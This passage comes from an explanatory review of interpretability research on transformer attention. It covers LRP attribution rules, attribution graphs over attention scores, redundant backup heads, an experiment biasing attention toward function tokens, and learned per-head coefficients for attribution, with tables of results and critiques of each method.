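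Their models had no feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They report that large models also form induction heads from the same basic parts, but it is much harder to explain a whole large model this completely.

### Explanations that hold the weights fixed

Freezing the attention weights can also make an explanation of a full transformer more accurate, which seems odd if attention matters. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every input word has a share. At each attention step, it needs a rule for dividing credit between the weights and the value vectors they multiply. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules in BERT. AttnLRP gives half the credit to the weights and passes it back through the softmax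 to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values.

The table shows the average correlation with leave-one-out scores.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

When You and colleagues applied rules to one layer at a time, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers. On SST, they peaked around layers 6 and 10.

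The result suggests that AttnLRP estimates the influence of the attention weights badly. Its softmax rule is a linear approximation around the current scores, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a word. CP-LRP can therefore be more accurate by leaving this influence out. That doesn't mean attention is unimportant in those layers, because CP-LRP holds the weights constant only while dividing the credit and still multiplies each value vector by its weight. The leave-one-out scores also come from runs in which BERT could compute new weights.

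Splitting credit equally is also somewhat arbitrary. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, AttnLRP's rule credits the 4 with 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, but with 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. In either order, setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes the whole 24.

The advantage of fixed weights is far from general. It almost disappears on IMDB, and AttnLRP did slightly better on SST in a test that removes words in order of importance. The study by You and colleagues tested only one language model, BERT, and removed words by masking them, which may itself disturb the model.

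Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a stand-in built from "features", directions in the model's states that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The method also freezes the attention weights, but does so to make these contributions add up.

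The model completed one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". In the graph, these letters trace back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. They write that the graph accounts for the information that moves between positions, "but not why the model moved that information".

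### Tracing why a head attended where it did

For some prompts, the omitted part is the main point. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model wrote the name because it attended to it earlier in the prompt.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to the attention scores. They describe the state at each position as a sum of features. If feature $m$ has strength $a_m$ at the query position and feature $n$ has strength $b_n$ at the key position, the score is approximately

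$$e_{ij}\approx\sum_{m,n}a_m\,b_n\;u_m^\top W_{QK}\,u_n$$

where $u_m$ and $u_n$ are the features' directions. Each term says how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. In the "Sally" example, the important heads were looking partly for any name and partly for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The information available for copying stayed the same, but the model stopped writing "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is better evidence about attention than deleting "Sally" would be, because deletion would also remove the name to copy.

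A heat map averaged over heads can hide differences between heads that affect the model's answer. In another case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" in both cases, but one group attends strongly when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

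The method explains scores better than it explains weights. A position can get a large weight because the other positions have low scores, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand. Their features also leave part of each state unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses the same question by searching for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align.

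### Backup heads

Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's attention heads to change its answer in the "Sally" example. They suspect a "hydra head" effect, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of "Sally". Head B adds 0.2, but it adds 1.9 when A is removed, so removing A lowers the score by only 0.3. If B's attention is frozen, removing A lowers the score by the full 2. The 0.3 measures how much the score depends on A when B can compensate, and the 2 measures what A contributed in the original run. The dispute over alternative weights depended on the same ambiguity in "the reason for a prediction".

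Removing heads one at a time can make most of a model's heads look as if they do nothing, because other heads may do the same work as the one removed. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn in 2019 and found that most contributed very little to performance. Removing heads together takes far more tests. BERT has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups soon become too numerous to try. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found redundant paths between heads in GPT-2 on a task in which the model has to name the right person in a sentence.

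A large effect from removing one head is therefore more informative than a small one, provided a control shows that the damage is specific, as it did in the Sudoku model.

### Moving attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to tokens they thought were useful instead of removing anything. They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay information across a sentence. If so, and if attention is what limits the relay, attending more to these function tokens should help the model use earlier context.

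In one experiment, researchers added a bias of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token, in all layers and heads of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models. With the largest bias, mean attention to function tokens five positions back rose by between 16% (from 0.0113 to 0.0131, in OPT) and 24% (from 0.0112 to 0.0139, in the smaller LLaMA).

| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
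| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | About 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive" and that function tokens matter because of the information in their states. The results are compatible with this, but the test is weak. Training has already adjusted the attention weights to make predictions accurate, so raising all the weights on function tokens should help little even if the model depends heavily on those tokens. Reducing those weights would have been a stronger test.

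The measurements are also uncertain. The paper reports points of "degradation" without defining the term for this experiment, and elsewhere uses it for both falling attention and worse predictions. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 relative to tokens without it, so the 16–24% rise they found is surprisingly small. It would make sense if function tokens already had roughly 80% of the attention. OPT's starting figure of 0.0113 is also its average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens. In the larger LLaMA, the 5-point loss was measured with a bias of only 0.1 and two seeds.

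The experiment compared each model with itself at a bias of zero, but did not test the same bias on other tokens. The paper's other experiments included matched controls. In one, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. The random words were inserted at random places, so their position may explain part of the difference.

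A final experiment asked models to recall one of four invented names. When the relevant fact was 80 tokens back, OPT ranked the right name first 84.0% of the time and the smaller LLaMA did so 58.5% of the time. OPT's attention declines less with distance, so its better recall is the expected result, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. Better evidence for their view is that both models recalled the right name more often at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention was much lower at 80. This comparison is also imperfect because the spacing between the facts changed too.

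### Learning which heads to trust

If heads differ so much in what they do, averaging their weights should be a poor way to estimate a word's influence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a piece of context $s$ the score

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's learned coefficient.

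Cohen-Wang and colleagues used interventions to set AT2's coefficients. For each of 2,000 training examples, they ran the model 32 times, each time blocking attention to a random half of the tokens and recording the probability of the original answer. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the changes in that probability. After these 64,000 runs, AT2 can score a new text without blocking anything.

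Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.3 and passage B a weight of 0.05, while a second head gives A 0.1 and B 0.6. Averaged across the heads, B scores higher, at 0.325 to 0.2. If training shows that the second head's weights are only weakly related to the answer, and the heads get coefficients of 1 and 0.05, A has the higher weighted sum, at 0.305 to 0.08.

On three language models of up to 8 billion parameters, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. Averaged attention did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new text. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a head's usefulness seems fairly stable across tasks.

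Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, apply the idea to models that reason about images. They removed random sets of image regions and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. These are the average rank correlations for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | Correlation | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 0.024 |
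| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |

Random scores probably do better than zero because they are all positive, so their sum still falls as more regions are removed. Averaged attention does little better than random scores, while the learned combination of the same weights does as well as much slower methods.

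Attention weights therefore contain a good deal of information about what a model uses, but learning to interpret them took thousands of interventions. The scores also don't show how an input had its effect. They count only direct attention from the answer, although a passage can also affect the answer through the states of later words, and they ignore the value vectors. Because the coefficients come from ordinary runs, such a method would probably overestimate the influence of the real topic in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, where attention to the word rose as its influence disappeared.
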